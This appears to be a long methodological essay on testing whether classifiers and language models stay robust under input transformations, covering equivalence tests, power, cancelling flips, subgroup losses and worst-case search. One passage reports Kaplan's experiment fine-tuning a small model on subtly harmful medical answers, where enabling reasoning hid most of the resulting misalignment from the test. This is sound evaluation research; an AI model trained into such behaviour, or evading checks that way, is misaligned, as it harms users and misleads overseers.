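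Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a language model that scores research proposals is replaced by a newer version. In one experiment, they gave both versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether the difference between their scores would shrink. It shrank by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations, and the data excluded effects of 0.143 or more. Because that limit came from the data, Zhang and Yang call it an exclusion bound and don't claim equivalence. Another effect, measured on only 33 proposals, had a bound of 0.427. They advise reading that result as inconclusive, since effects well below such a bound could still matter.

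Publishing the interval lets readers apply their own margins. A reader who had already set a margin of 0.06 for their application could conclude from the worked example's interval that the loss is acceptable, but a reader with a margin of 0.03 could not.

### How many items the test needs

The power of these tests is the probability of passing when the true gap really is small enough. For non-inferiority, the evaluator passes if the estimated gap is below m − 1.645 SE, where SE is the standard error. If the true gap is δ, the estimate has an approximately normal distribution around δ, so

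power = Φ((m − δ)/SE − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Power is 80% when the expression in brackets equals 0.842, which means that (m − δ)/SE must be 2.487.

Equivalence is harder to show because the estimate must also be above −m + 1.645 SE. If the true gap is zero, the estimate has to land within m − 1.645 SE of its own average. The probability of that is Φ(m/SE − 1.645) minus the equal probability in the lower tail, 1 − Φ(m/SE − 1.645). This gives the formula that Knopov and Shvai also derive:

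power = 2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1,

or zero if the result is negative. For 80% power, Φ has to be 0.90 and not 0.80, because the estimate can miss on either side. The expression in brackets is then 1.282, and m/SE must be 2.926.

In the worked example, SE is 0.0185 with 1,000 items and shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so it is about 0.585/√n. The table gives the number of items needed for 80% power if the flip rate and the share of positives stay the same:

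| Margin | True gap | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 850 | 1,170 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 2,350 | 2,350 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 2,350 | 3,260 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 5,300 | 7,300 |

The 1,000 items in the worked example are too few for a margin of 0.03. Their 90% interval is 0.061 wide, so it can't fit between −0.03 and 0.03, a range of only 0.06. Even with no true loss, the non-inferiority test would have passed only about half the time.

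The true gap affects the number of items needed more than anything else in the table. Planning for a gap of zero gives the smallest number, but many transformations lower F1 somewhat. If the true loss is 0.02, distinguishing it from 0.03 takes nine times as many items as distinguishing zero from 0.03. The two tests then need the same number of items, because 0.02 is so far from the lower limit of −0.03 that this limit hardly matters.

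These numbers also depend on a flip rate estimated from only 52 flips. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 6.6%, so the estimate of 2,350 items could range from about 1,700 to 3,000. Knopov and Shvai found in simulations that planning with an upper confidence limit for the pilot variance greatly reduces the risk of running too small a study. It's also important to fix the number of items in advance, because an evaluator who checks the interval after every batch and stops as soon as it passes will make false claims more than 5% of the time.

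When the claim concerns a training method, an equivalence test can fail because there were too few training runs. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison with two runs per method, where the average AUROC scores were within 0.006 of each other but the equivalence test at a margin of 0.01 failed. They estimate that the test had about a 3% chance of passing with two runs, and that 80% power would take 12 runs per method even if the methods were exactly equal. Two runs give a poor estimate of the variation between runs, so their 95% interval for the required number is wide, from 4 to 3,542. The normal approximation is also poor with so few runs, but *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives an exact calculation for normally distributed data.

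### An audit of published equivalence claims

In an August 2026 audit, Singh examined how often people state a margin when they claim that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. Nearly all the claims were about accuracy, and none were about F1. Singh collected 17 claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and excluded one because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source.

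None of the remaining 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but each was a measured result, such as the percentage of the original accuracy that the compressed model retained. One vendor's document came close to discussing a margin when it noted that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

The audit doesn't show that the claims are false, or even that most of the tests were too small. Five of the 16 couldn't be assessed because too little was reported. Singh checked the other 11 against a margin of two percentage points, using typical rates of disagreement between compressed and original models, and ten had enough items. The exception was the paper on GPTQ, a widely used compression method, which had 1,838 items but needed 2,010 by this calculation. Singh does not call that claim underpowered,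 because a slightly lower rate of disagreement would have made 1,838 items sufficient.

Singh's analysis also shows how much the conclusions depend on where the margin comes from. For a time, Singh used the largest difference reported in each source as the margin for that source, and four or five of the claims then seemed to rest on too few items. Singh later withdrew that reading because nobody had set those measured differences as limits. A loss also can never pass a test that uses that same loss as the margin, because the upper end of its interval is always above the estimate.

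Singh's audit uses the wrong value in its sample-size formula for an equivalence test with 80% power and a true difference of zero. It uses 0.842, which the appendix doesn't justify, instead of the 1.282 in the calculation above. With 0.842, m/SE is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 and the power is 2Φ(0.842) − 1, or 60%. Singh's sample sizes are correct for a non-inferiority test, but an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 39% more items.

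For 10 of the 11 claims, the correction makes no difference because the test sets are large. For GPTQ, it raises the requirement from 2,010 items to about 2,780. Singh also tried a lower disagreement rate, the first quartile of the comparable cases, at which 1,364 items seemed to be enough. The correction raises that figure to about 1,890, so the 1,838 items in the GPTQ paper are slightly too few even at that rate.

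Evaluators should not use Singh's tables to plan a test of F1, because the variance per item can be much larger for F1 than for accuracy. For accuracy, it is roughly the flip rate, which is 0.052 in the worked example. For F1, it is 0.342. With a margin of 0.03 and a true gap of zero, an equivalence test would need about 500 items for accuracy and 3,260 for F1.

### A five-line reporting standard

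Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should report five things. In the worked example, they would look like this:

1. **The margin.** The largest acceptable loss is 0.03 in binary F1, fixed before the test.
2. **The paired test at that margin.** The 90% interval runs from −0.008 to 0.053, so the test does not show non-inferiority.
3. **The changes in individual items, beside the net difference.** The gap is 0.022, and 52 of the 1,000 predictions flipped.
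4. **The number of items, beside the number required.** The test had 1,000 items, and 80% power would have taken about 2,350 even with no true loss.
5. **The output for every item.** A file gives the correct label and both predictions for each of the 1,000 items.

Singh's own example of the standard compares two compressed models on 1,000 maths problems, with a margin of two percentage points. It gives a 95% interval from −2.24 to 1.34 points but omits the result of the equivalence test, which is part of the standard's second line.

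None of the 16 audited sources published item-by-item outputs for the tasks behind its claim, though three did so for other tasks. Singh considers this the most useful omission to fix. Anyone can supply a missing margin later, and a test that was too small can be repeated with more items, but nobody outside the organisation can run the paired test without the individual outputs. For a few thousand items, the file would take up only a few megabytes.

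## Failures that a small gap can hide

A classifier may have failed on many of the test items even when the F1 gap is precisely estimated, close to zero and well inside the margin. F1 depends only on the total numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives in each condition, and very different sets of predictions can have the same totals, or different totals that give the same F1.

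### Flips that cancel

A flip is a loss if the prediction was right natively and wrong after the transformation, and a gain if it went from wrong to right. Suppose K items are right in both conditions, L are losses and G are gains. Then K + L items are right natively and K + G after the transformation, so the number of correct predictions falls by

(K + L) − (K + G) = L − G.

With two classes, every flip is a loss or a gain, so there are L + G flips. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, give the same two equations and a small example. They shuffled the image features inside a vision-language model and found two losses and two gains across 64 questions, so the number of correct answers stayed the same.

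In the worked example, the classifier stops flagging 16 positives and starts flagging 14 negatives, but it also corrects its errors on 10 other positives and 12 other negatives. The number of correct predictions therefore falls by 30 − 22 = 8, while 52 predictions, or 5.2% of the items, flip. F1 treats the two classes differently, but flips still cancel within each class. The gap of 0.022 depends only on the net changes, which are six fewer true positives and two more false positives. It would have been the same if the classifier had lost 40 positives and gained 34.

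Most published evidence on cancelling flips concerns accuracy, not F1. Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, tested language models that write assertions, which are formal statements of what a circuit design must do. The test set had 40 programs with 295 behaviours to describe. Aditi rewrote the programs in three ways that left their behaviour unchanged. One of these gave every signal a neutral name such as id_000, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rose from 53.9% to 63.7%. The model now got 60 behaviours right that it had originally got wrong, but it failed on 31 of the 159 (19.5%) that it had originally got right.

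The other model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is closer to the small-gap case. Renaming lowered its accuracy by only 1.0 point, but 10.2% of its originally correct outputs became incorrect. Aditi read 30 such losses from across the study and found no scoring errors. The estimates are rough because there were only 40 programs. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's 19.5% runs from 8.8% to 30.6%, and the interval for its rise in accuracy includes zero.

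Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested three models that decide where to click in a screenshot of a web page. Each model did 390 tasks with two kinds of instruction and two reasoning settings, which makes 4,680 before-and-after pairs for each visual change. Restyling the page flipped 698 predictions, 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, for a net loss of 58. Zooming out to 70% flipped about as many, 726, but 485 of those went from right to wrong, so the net loss was 244, about four times as large.

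Wang and colleagues describe the net effect of restyling as statistically indistinguishable from zero, since only one of their 12 separate tests found a significant loss. A single test on all 698 flips would give a p-value of about 0.03 if the flips were independent, which they aren't, because the same 390 tasks appear 12 times. Still, a real loss of about one point is plausible.

In a study of compressed language models, Singh changed the model and kept the inputs the same. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those they differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 items went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. Singh warns that this case is not typical, and that exact ties are more likely with few items.

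| Comparison | Predictions | Losses | Gains | Net loss (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1,000 | 30 | 22 | 0.8 | 5.2% |
| Aditi, Qwen, renaming | 295 | 21 | 18 | 1.0 | 13.2% |
| Aditi, DeepSeek, renaming | 295 | 31 | 60 | −9.8 | 30.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, restyling | 4,680 | 378 | 320 | 1.2 | 14.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, zoom | 4,680 | 485 | 241 | 5.2 | 15.5% |
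| Singh, extreme case | 198 | 34 | 34 | 0.0 | 34.3% |

(For the models that Aditi and Wang and colleagues tested, a flip means a change between right and wrong.)

Across all of Singh's comparisons, a median of 12.0% of items flipped between right and wrong, while accuracy changed by a median of 2.2 points, a ratio of about five to one. The ratio may not hold for other tests, because it depends on the number of items. If 12% of items flip and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the median change in accuracy is about 2.3 points with 100 items and 0.7 points with 1,000. Adding items makes the gap smaller and more precise but doesn't lower the flip rate.

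A single run in each condition can't show how much of the change in a model's answers is random, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, collected 20 answers to each question in each condition. In the altered condition, a long passage of meaningless made-up words came before the question. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same to within 0.1 points. But on the tenth of the questions where it lost most, accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points after correcting for sampling noise. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models they ran without reasoning. Its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of four benchmarks, but it lost between 4.3 and 12.2 points on the worst tenth of questions.

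The affected questions were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. An evaluator therefore can't use one model to find the items that will be fragile for another.

There is some evidence for F1 too. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested programs that judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. They compared different ways of making the same kind of edit, keeping the number and locations of the edits the same. Some of these ways caused similar losses in F1 but different errors.

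A very high score limits how many flips can be hidden. With two classes and an unchanged correct label, every flip is an error in one of the two conditions, so there can't be more flips than total errors across both. In the worked example, 80 errors natively and 88 after the transformation allow at most 168 flips. A classifier with five errors per 1,000 items in each condition could have at most ten flips per 1,000 items.

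### Misses and false positives that trade off

F1 can also stay the same while the kind of error changes. With 200 positives, F1 equals 2TP/(TP + FP + 200), which is 0.80 whenever FP = 1.5 × TP − 200. All of these results satisfy that equation:

| True positives | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 1 | 66 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 140 | 10 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
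| 160 | 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 180 | 70 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The third row is the native condition of the worked example. If a transformation changed the classifier's results to those in the second row, the F1 gap would be zero, but the classifier would miss 60 positives instead of 40. This can easily happen when a transformation lowers all of the classifier's scores and the threshold stays the same.

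A margin allows even larger changes. If F1 may fall by 0.03, to 0.77, a classifier with no false positives could pass with only 126 true positives and 74 misses, a recall of 0.63. A classifier with no misses could pass with 119 false positives, three times as many as before.

*LLMxCPG* (2025) presents a system that uses language models to find security flaws in code. It reports tests on SVEN, a set of vulnerable and safe code samples, before and after moving each function's code into a separate function. F1 fell by only 0.005, from 0.705 to 0.700, but recall fell from 0.953 to 0.868 while precision rose from 0.559 to 0.586. The published rates are consistent with 129 vulnerable samples, of which the system missed 6 before the change and 17 after. Even an unpaired 95% interval for the loss of recall, from about 0.02 to 0.15, excludes zero.

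On another set, PrimeVul, the same edit raised F1 from 0.621 to 0.675. Recall rose from 0.450 to 0.675, but precision fell from 1.000 to 0.675. The system had raised no false alarms before the edit, and afterwards about a third of its alarms were false. A team that has to investigate every alarm might well prefer the original behaviour, despite its lower F1.

The evaluator should therefore report the gaps in recall and precision as well, each with its own interval. For recall, the interval needs only the flips among the positives. With 16 losses and 10 gains among 200 positives, the gap is 6/200 = 0.030 and its standard error is √(26 − 6²/200)/200 = 0.025. For precision, the item-by-item method used earlier for F1 works with different contributions. If the classifier flags M items and has precision p, a true positive contributes (1 − p)/M, a false positive contributes −p/M, and an item it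 doesn't flag contributes nothing. The worked example then gives:

| Score | Native | Transformed | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.022 | −0.014 to 0.058 |
| Recall | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.030 | −0.020 to 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.014 | −0.027 to 0.056 |

The paired bootstrap produces the intervals for F1, precision and recall from the same redraws. The interval for recall is wider than the one for F1, so a test set just large enough for the F1 interval to fit within a margin may be too small for the recall interval to fit within the same margin.

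These gaps also hold only for the threshold used in the test. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives an example, though it changed the model rather than the inputs. Letting models reason before answering improved overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text, but at a threshold that allows only 1% false positives, one classifier's recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. An operator who needs so few false positives should measure the gap in recall at that threshold.

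### A loss concentrated in one subgroup

Suppose 20 of the 200 positives in the worked example are messages about self-harm, and the classifier natively detects 16 of them, a recall of 0.8. If the transformation lowers recall on these messages to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the classifier detects only 6. True positives fall from 160 to 150, and F1 falls from 0.800 to 300/390 = 0.769. An overall gap of about 0.03 hides the loss of most detections in the group where a miss may do the greatest harm. If the classifier also detected ten more positives among the other messages, the overall gap would be zero.

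In this example, when recall falls in one subgroup, overall F1 drops by roughly 0.6 times the subgroup's share of the positives times its fall in recall. If the subgroup has 10% of the positives and its recall falls by 0.5, F1 drops by about 0.03 (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5). If a subgroup with 2% of the positives lost all its detections, F1 would drop by only about 0.01.

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) shows how much pooling can dilute an improvement in accuracy. The study tested models that judge whether claims containing numbers are true. One Spanish test contained 553 true claims made false by altering their numbers, and 5,578 claims that were already false. Training on altered claims raised accuracy on the 553 from 73.7% to 97.1%, a gain of 23.4 points. The pooled gain was only 2.45 points, because the original model already did well on the much larger group. A 23.4-point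 loss on the 553 would be just as hard to see in the pooled results.

The remedy is to report results by subgroup, but small subgroups give wide intervals. In the worked example, 13% of the positives flip. At that rate, the 95% interval for the recall gap is about ±0.16 with 20 positives and ±0.05 with 200. A drop in recall from 0.8 to 0.3 would show up clearly even with 20 positives, but a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 probably wouldn't. An evaluator who wants to rule out moderate losses in a subgroup has to collect extra positives from it.

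Evaluators should choose the subgroups before seeing the results, and correct for multiple comparisons if there are many subgroups. If they notice another subgroup while reading the lost items, they should test it on new items.

### Classifiers with nothing to lose

A classifier that flags everything is perfectly stable. At prevalence π, its true positives are a share π of all items, its false positives are a share 1 − π, and it has no misses, so

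F1 = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π).

A classifier that labels every input positive has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the prevalence of the positive class. Its F1 is 0.33 at a prevalence of 20%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. A transformation that leaves the true labels unchanged can't change this F1 or flip any predictions, so measuring both the gap and the flips doesn't show that the classifier ignores its input.

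*AEGIS* (2026), which introduces another vulnerability detector, illustrates this with 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones. Labelling every function vulnerable gives a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.67, but a false-positive rate of 100%. The paper therefore also reports how often a detector flags the vulnerable version of a function and clears the repaired one, which is zero if it labels every function vulnerable.

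About half of the SVEN set is vulnerable, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.67. The system's F1 of 0.705 was only slightly better. After another edit, which renamed the functions' parameters, its F1 was 0.614, worse than flagging everything.

In a task with several classes, a trivial classifier can get a high micro-F1 if one class is very common. Of the 333 Polish prompts that Górski and colleagues used, 322 are about crime, so flagging every prompt as crime gives a micro-F1 of 0.910, slightly better than the tuned Sójka's 0.903. The trivial classifier's macro-F1 is only 0.197, compared with 0.782 for Sójka.

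Macro-F1 isn't always a good safeguard. *CHD-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can diagnose congenital heart disease from scans. A baseline that ignores the scan has an average macro-F1 of 0.20, and three of the models scored between 0.18 and 0.23. Blurring or rotating the scans could not lower the baseline's score. More generally, a classifier that ignores the altered part of the input will have a gap of zero, whether or not it has learned anything about the task.

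Tuning the threshold for F1 makes this problem worse. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every item the same score, and so has no information about the labels, flagging every item maximizes expected F1. So if a transformation destroys all the information in the scores and the evaluator re-tunes the threshold, F1 falls only to about 2π/(1 + π). With 90% positives and a native F1 of 0.96, the gap would be about 0.01, well within a margin of 0.03, even though the classifier had become useless.

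A report should therefore give the F1 of flagging everything next to both measured scores, along with the false-positive rate in each condition.

### When flips matter

Cancelling flips may be harmless when only totals matter. If a company uses a classifier to estimate how much spam it receives, it doesn't matter which messages the classifier gets wrong. The same is often true of a spam filter that processes each message once, if all misses are about equally harmful and so are all false positives. The filter in the worked example misses 46 positives after the transformation instead of 40. In that case, the change in which messages it misses does no harm beyond that of the six extra misses.

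Requiring zero flips would also penalize improvement. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite changed 60 outputs from wrong to right, and each change counted as a flip.

Some flips are rerun noise, which a second native run can measure. Aditi doesn't report a rerun, so some of the losses in that study may have nothing to do with the rewriting, although both models always chose the most probable next word, which should reduce such noise. In other tests, noise explains little. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared item-by-item changes after rewording a prompt with changes after running the same prompt again. The standard deviation of the changes was about 58 times as large after rewording for one model and 11 times as large for another. Most of the gains and losses after rewording offset each other, so the average score changed little.

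Flips can also affect items that are not borderline. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that uncertain answers tended to change more, but the correlation was modest (0.21) once they measured uncertainty and change on separate sets of answers. Ambiguity in the question made no difference.

Consistency matters when someone can choose the wording. Suppose a sender can submit a harmful message in both its native and its transformed form and succeeds if either gets through. In the worked example, the classifier flags only 144 of the 200 positives in both forms, so its effective recall is 0.72. This figure can't be calculated from the published recalls of 0.80 and 0.77 alone. Even if the transformation led the classifier to catch as many new messages as it missed, the sender could still get all of those messages through, because only one form of each has to work.

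Changes in individual answers also matter when people will compare decisions. If a moderation system removes a post in one language but allows its translation, the affected users have a reasonable complaint, even if the system makes equally many errors in both languages. Such changes matter too when later work depends on earlier outputs. An engineer who has checked that an assertion is correct doesn't want to check it again after only renaming some variables. Zhang and colleagues give the example of AI agents that carry out long tasks, where one changed answer may trigger an irreversible action or cause errors in later steps.

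Disagreement can also help find errors. With two classes, if the transformation leaves the correct label unchanged and the predictions differ, one of them must be wrong. Aditi suggests generating assertions from several equivalent versions of a program and checking the ones that disagree, but does not test the idea. Comparing versions can't catch errors that occur in all of them. In the worked example, it would flag all 52 flips but miss the 58 items that the classifier gets wrong in both conditions.

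### Measuring consistency

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose prediction changes between the two conditions. It doesn't require labels, so an operator can compute it on a large sample of real messages that would be expensive to label for F1. But it counts corrected errors as well as new ones, and it falls when the sample includes more easy negatives. Adding 9,000 negatives that the classifier never flags would lower it from 5.2% to 0.52%.

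With more than two classes, the definition of a flip rate needs to include which changes count. Wei and colleagues separate errors that stay the same from errors that change into a different wrong answer. In the second kind, the prediction changes but is still wrong, so a count of changed predictions can be higher than a count of changes between right and wrong.

Another measure is the share of originally correct items that the classifier gets wrong in the other condition. In the worked example, this is 30/920 = 3.3% for all originally correct items and 16/160 = 10% for the positives detected natively. The second figure is more informative when positives are rare, because extra negatives can't dilute it. Its 95% interval is about 6% to 16%.

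The share lost can't be negative, so rerun noise alone makes it greater than zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence that the transformation had an effect, and Aditi explicitly avoids reading it that way. The evaluator can compare the share lost with the share lost in a native rerun. The measure also leaves out gains, which is why *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports both how often paraphrasing makes a correct answer wrong and how often it makes a wrong answer correct. In the worked example, the classifier corrects 22 of its 80 native errors, or 27.5%.

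*Same Question, Different Answers* also counts the questions on which a model gives at least two different answers across a set of paraphrases. This count tends to rise with the number of paraphrases, so studies that use different numbers of paraphrases are not comparable on this measure. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5.2% chance of changing the prediction, the prediction would change at least once on 41% of questions. The true figure would probably be lower, because predictions tend to change repeatedly on the same fragile questions.

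Low values on all these measures can also reflect a weak classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed from question to question on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but it had answered only 3.8% correctly to begin with, so its accuracy could not fall much.

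## How far a small gap supports a claim of robustness

A small, precisely estimated gap supports a narrow claim. One of the invented results in the earlier table of outcomes had a gap of 0.012, with a 90% interval from 0.004 to 0.020. It supports the claim that the average loss in F1 is below 0.020 for this classifier at this threshold, on items from the same source transformed by this procedure.

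People usually want to make a broader claim, such as that the classifier is "robust to paraphrase" or "works in Hindi". The confidence interval covers only uncertainty from the sampling of items, so the broader claim also needs other evidence.

### Whether the test could have found a weakness

A gap can be small because the classifier is robust or because the transformation was too mild. A program that changes one letter in a 200-word message will rarely affect any classifier's prediction.

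Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one and find no difference. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, perhaps because the patients didn't take them. Such a trial needs what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. A notice from the FDA, the US drug regulator, on the international guidance document E10 explains this as the ability to detect a difference between treatments when there is one. For non-inferiority and equivalence trials, the FDA's edition of E10 discusses supporting assay sensitivity with historical evidence of sensitivity to the drug's effects and with appropriate conduct of the trial.

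A robustness test can have the same two kinds of support. The historical evidence would be earlier results in which the same transformation, at the same strength, lowered the F1 of similar classifiers. Checking the conduct of the test means confirming that the text changed and that no spelling corrector undid the changes before the text reached the classifier.

A positive control is more direct. The evaluator adds a comparison that should show a drop in F1, either by running a classifier with a known weakness on the same pairs of items or by running the classifier under test in a much more strongly changed condition. If F1 doesn't drop in the control either, the small gap is not evidence of robustness.

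The control's loss has to be large enough for the test to detect. Kaplan calculates the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the worked example that is 2.8 × 0.0185 = 0.052, so the test would often miss the loss in a control with an expected loss of 0.03.

For a positive control, Kaplan kept the questions the same and changed the model. Kaplan trained copies of a small language model on 6,000 medical answers, varied the share that were subtly harmful, and measured the share of each copy's answers that were aligned (safe and acceptable), not F1. On questions about self-interest, the copy trained only on harmful answers was aligned 12 percentage points less often than the copy trained only on correct ones (95% interval 8 to 17). The questions could therefore detect a change of that size.

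Kaplan also tested intermediate doses, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The table gives the change in the aligned share, in points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan found no detectable change up to a dose of 75%, even though the positive control had worked. With reasoning off, the same 75% copy was 30 points less aligned. So a control at one extreme strength doesn't show that a test would catch a moderate weakness. The results also apply only to the settings used. If the operator of a language-model classifier later switches off its reasoning to save money, a gap measured with reasoning on no longer applies.

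A transformation can be applied at a series of strengths, like a series of doses, such as typing errors in 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the words. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied seven kinds of change to 100 grade-school maths problems, at five levels each. A language model generated the altered versions, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673. For most kinds of change, Golsefid assigned levels by how much the text actually changed, rather than by the level requested. Otherwise the generator could produce "level 5" paraphrases almost identical to the originals, which would make every model look robust.

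Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest perturbation level at which its accuracy (not F1) falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o mini did not collapse under paraphrasing, even at level 5, but it collapsed at level 1 when irrelevant sentences were added. Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, withstood irrelevant sentences but collapsed at level 2 under typing noise.

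The 80% threshold is lenient, since GPT-4o mini's accuracy could fall from 0.89 to 0.72 without counting as a collapse. Golsefid gives no confidence intervals. The 605 tests with irrelevant sentences average about 120 per level, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so the exact collapse points are uncertain.

### From one kind of change to others

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, give the clearest evidence that results for one kind of change don't carry over to another. They made 15 changes to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured the loss of accuracy (not F1) in eight language models. The table shows four of the models, with losses in percentage points and 95% intervals in brackets:

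| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 (3.5 to 17.5) | 16.5 (10.4 to 24.4) | 1.0 (0.2 to 2.5) | 0.6 (0.1 to 1.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 (5.0 to 17.2) | 21.6 (15.1 to 28.5) | 14.8 (9.1 to 20.3) | 0.0 (0.0 to 1.1) |

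Padding means adding five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the question. Padding with quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about half, from 43.5% to 21.9%, but an evaluator who tested the model only with paraphrases would have found no loss.

Each figure is the largest loss among the changes of that kind, and the individual losses can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.2 points when the text had extra spaces around punctuation and 6.5 points when it had random runs of spaces. Word-level noise includes six changes and each of the other kinds includes three, so a large loss was more likely to appear in its column. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.0 because its accuracy rose by 1.8 to 3.2 points under the three types of paraphrase, and the table counts a gain as zero loss.

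The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples only the six benchmarks, so they show how much the average loss depends on the choice of benchmarks. Six is very few for a bootstrap, and for an ordinary average the resulting interval is about 30% narrower than one from the t distribution. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between paraphrase and padding is far too large for this to matter. For GPT-5, the two intervals overlap so much that they don't show whether paraphrase or padding does more harm.

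The small losses from paraphrasing may also reflect a weak test. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that rewriting questions with a language model may standardize their wording and make them easier.

Results for translation into some languages don't carry over to others either. The IndicGuard model's gap of 0.0121 was for ten languages that were all in its training data. Bramhecha and colleagues also tested it on six languages that were not. Its F1 on user messages was 0.891 in English but ranged from 0.753 in Konkani to 0.839 in Nepali, which makes the gaps 0.05 to 0.14. (They label these scores as macro-F1, and the English one may be a weighted average.)

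### The average and the worst case

An ordinary F1 gap is an average over versions of the text that nobody chose for their effect on the classifier. The worst case is the lowest F1 that someone could produce by choosing among the versions. The worst case matters most when people have a reason to look for wording that the classifier gets wrong.

In the worked example, if each item appears in whichever form gives the wrong answer, recall falls to 0.72, as calculated earlier, with 144 true positives and 56 misses. A negative counts as a false positive if the classifier flags it in either form, which gives 28 + 12 + 14 = 54 false positives. F1 is then 288/398 = 0.724, so the loss is 0.076 instead of 0.022, even though each item has only one alternative form.

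Worst-case recall falls further as the number of alternative rewordings grows. If ten rewordings each lost 10% of the natively detected positives, as the transformation in the example does, and the losses were independent, only 35% of those positives would still be detected under all ten, and worst-case recall would be 0.28. In practice the losses would overlap, so worst-case recall would be higher.

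Random sampling can bound the average but not the worst case. If an evaluator draws 300 rewordings at random and none lowers F1 by more than 0.03, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of such rewordings would lower it that much. That is reassuring if rewordings arise by chance. But if the share is close to 1%, someone looking for a rewording that does will probably find one within a few hundred tries.

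The alternative is to search. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) combined four kinds of change, each at six levels from none to strong, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. In one test, the changes were synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation, and a classifier decided whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Its accuracy was 91.2% on 1,000 unaltered pairs.

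A strong enough combination of changes will make any text unreadable, so Arif and colleagues looked for the best trade-offs between damage to the classifier's performance and closeness to the original text. A combination qualified if no other did at least as well on both counts and better on one. They found 13 of these when they measured closeness by overlapping sequences of characters. Eleven of the 13 used two or more kinds of change, so testing each kind separately would have missed them.

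That count is less striking than it seems, because 1,275 of the 1,295 combinations that alter the text use two or more kinds of change. Single kinds make up 1.5% of the combinations but 15% of the best trade-offs. The paper plots the losses without listing them, so it's hard to tell how much damage the combinations add. In a different case, Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to Qwen3 8B on MMLU, and some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did.

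Arif and colleagues' search method had to test between 36% and 89% of the combinations to find all the best trade-offs, and on the Quora pairs a simpler genetic algorithm tended to find them sooner. If the classifier takes little compute, an evaluator might as well test all 1,296 combinations. A search is more useful with six kinds of change, which would give 46,656 combinations.

The largest loss found in a search can overstate or understate the true worst case. Choosing the worst of many noisy results exaggerates the loss, so the evaluator should measure the chosen combination again on new items. But the search covers only the listed changes, and a change outside the list may lower F1 more.

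### Translated text and text that people wrote

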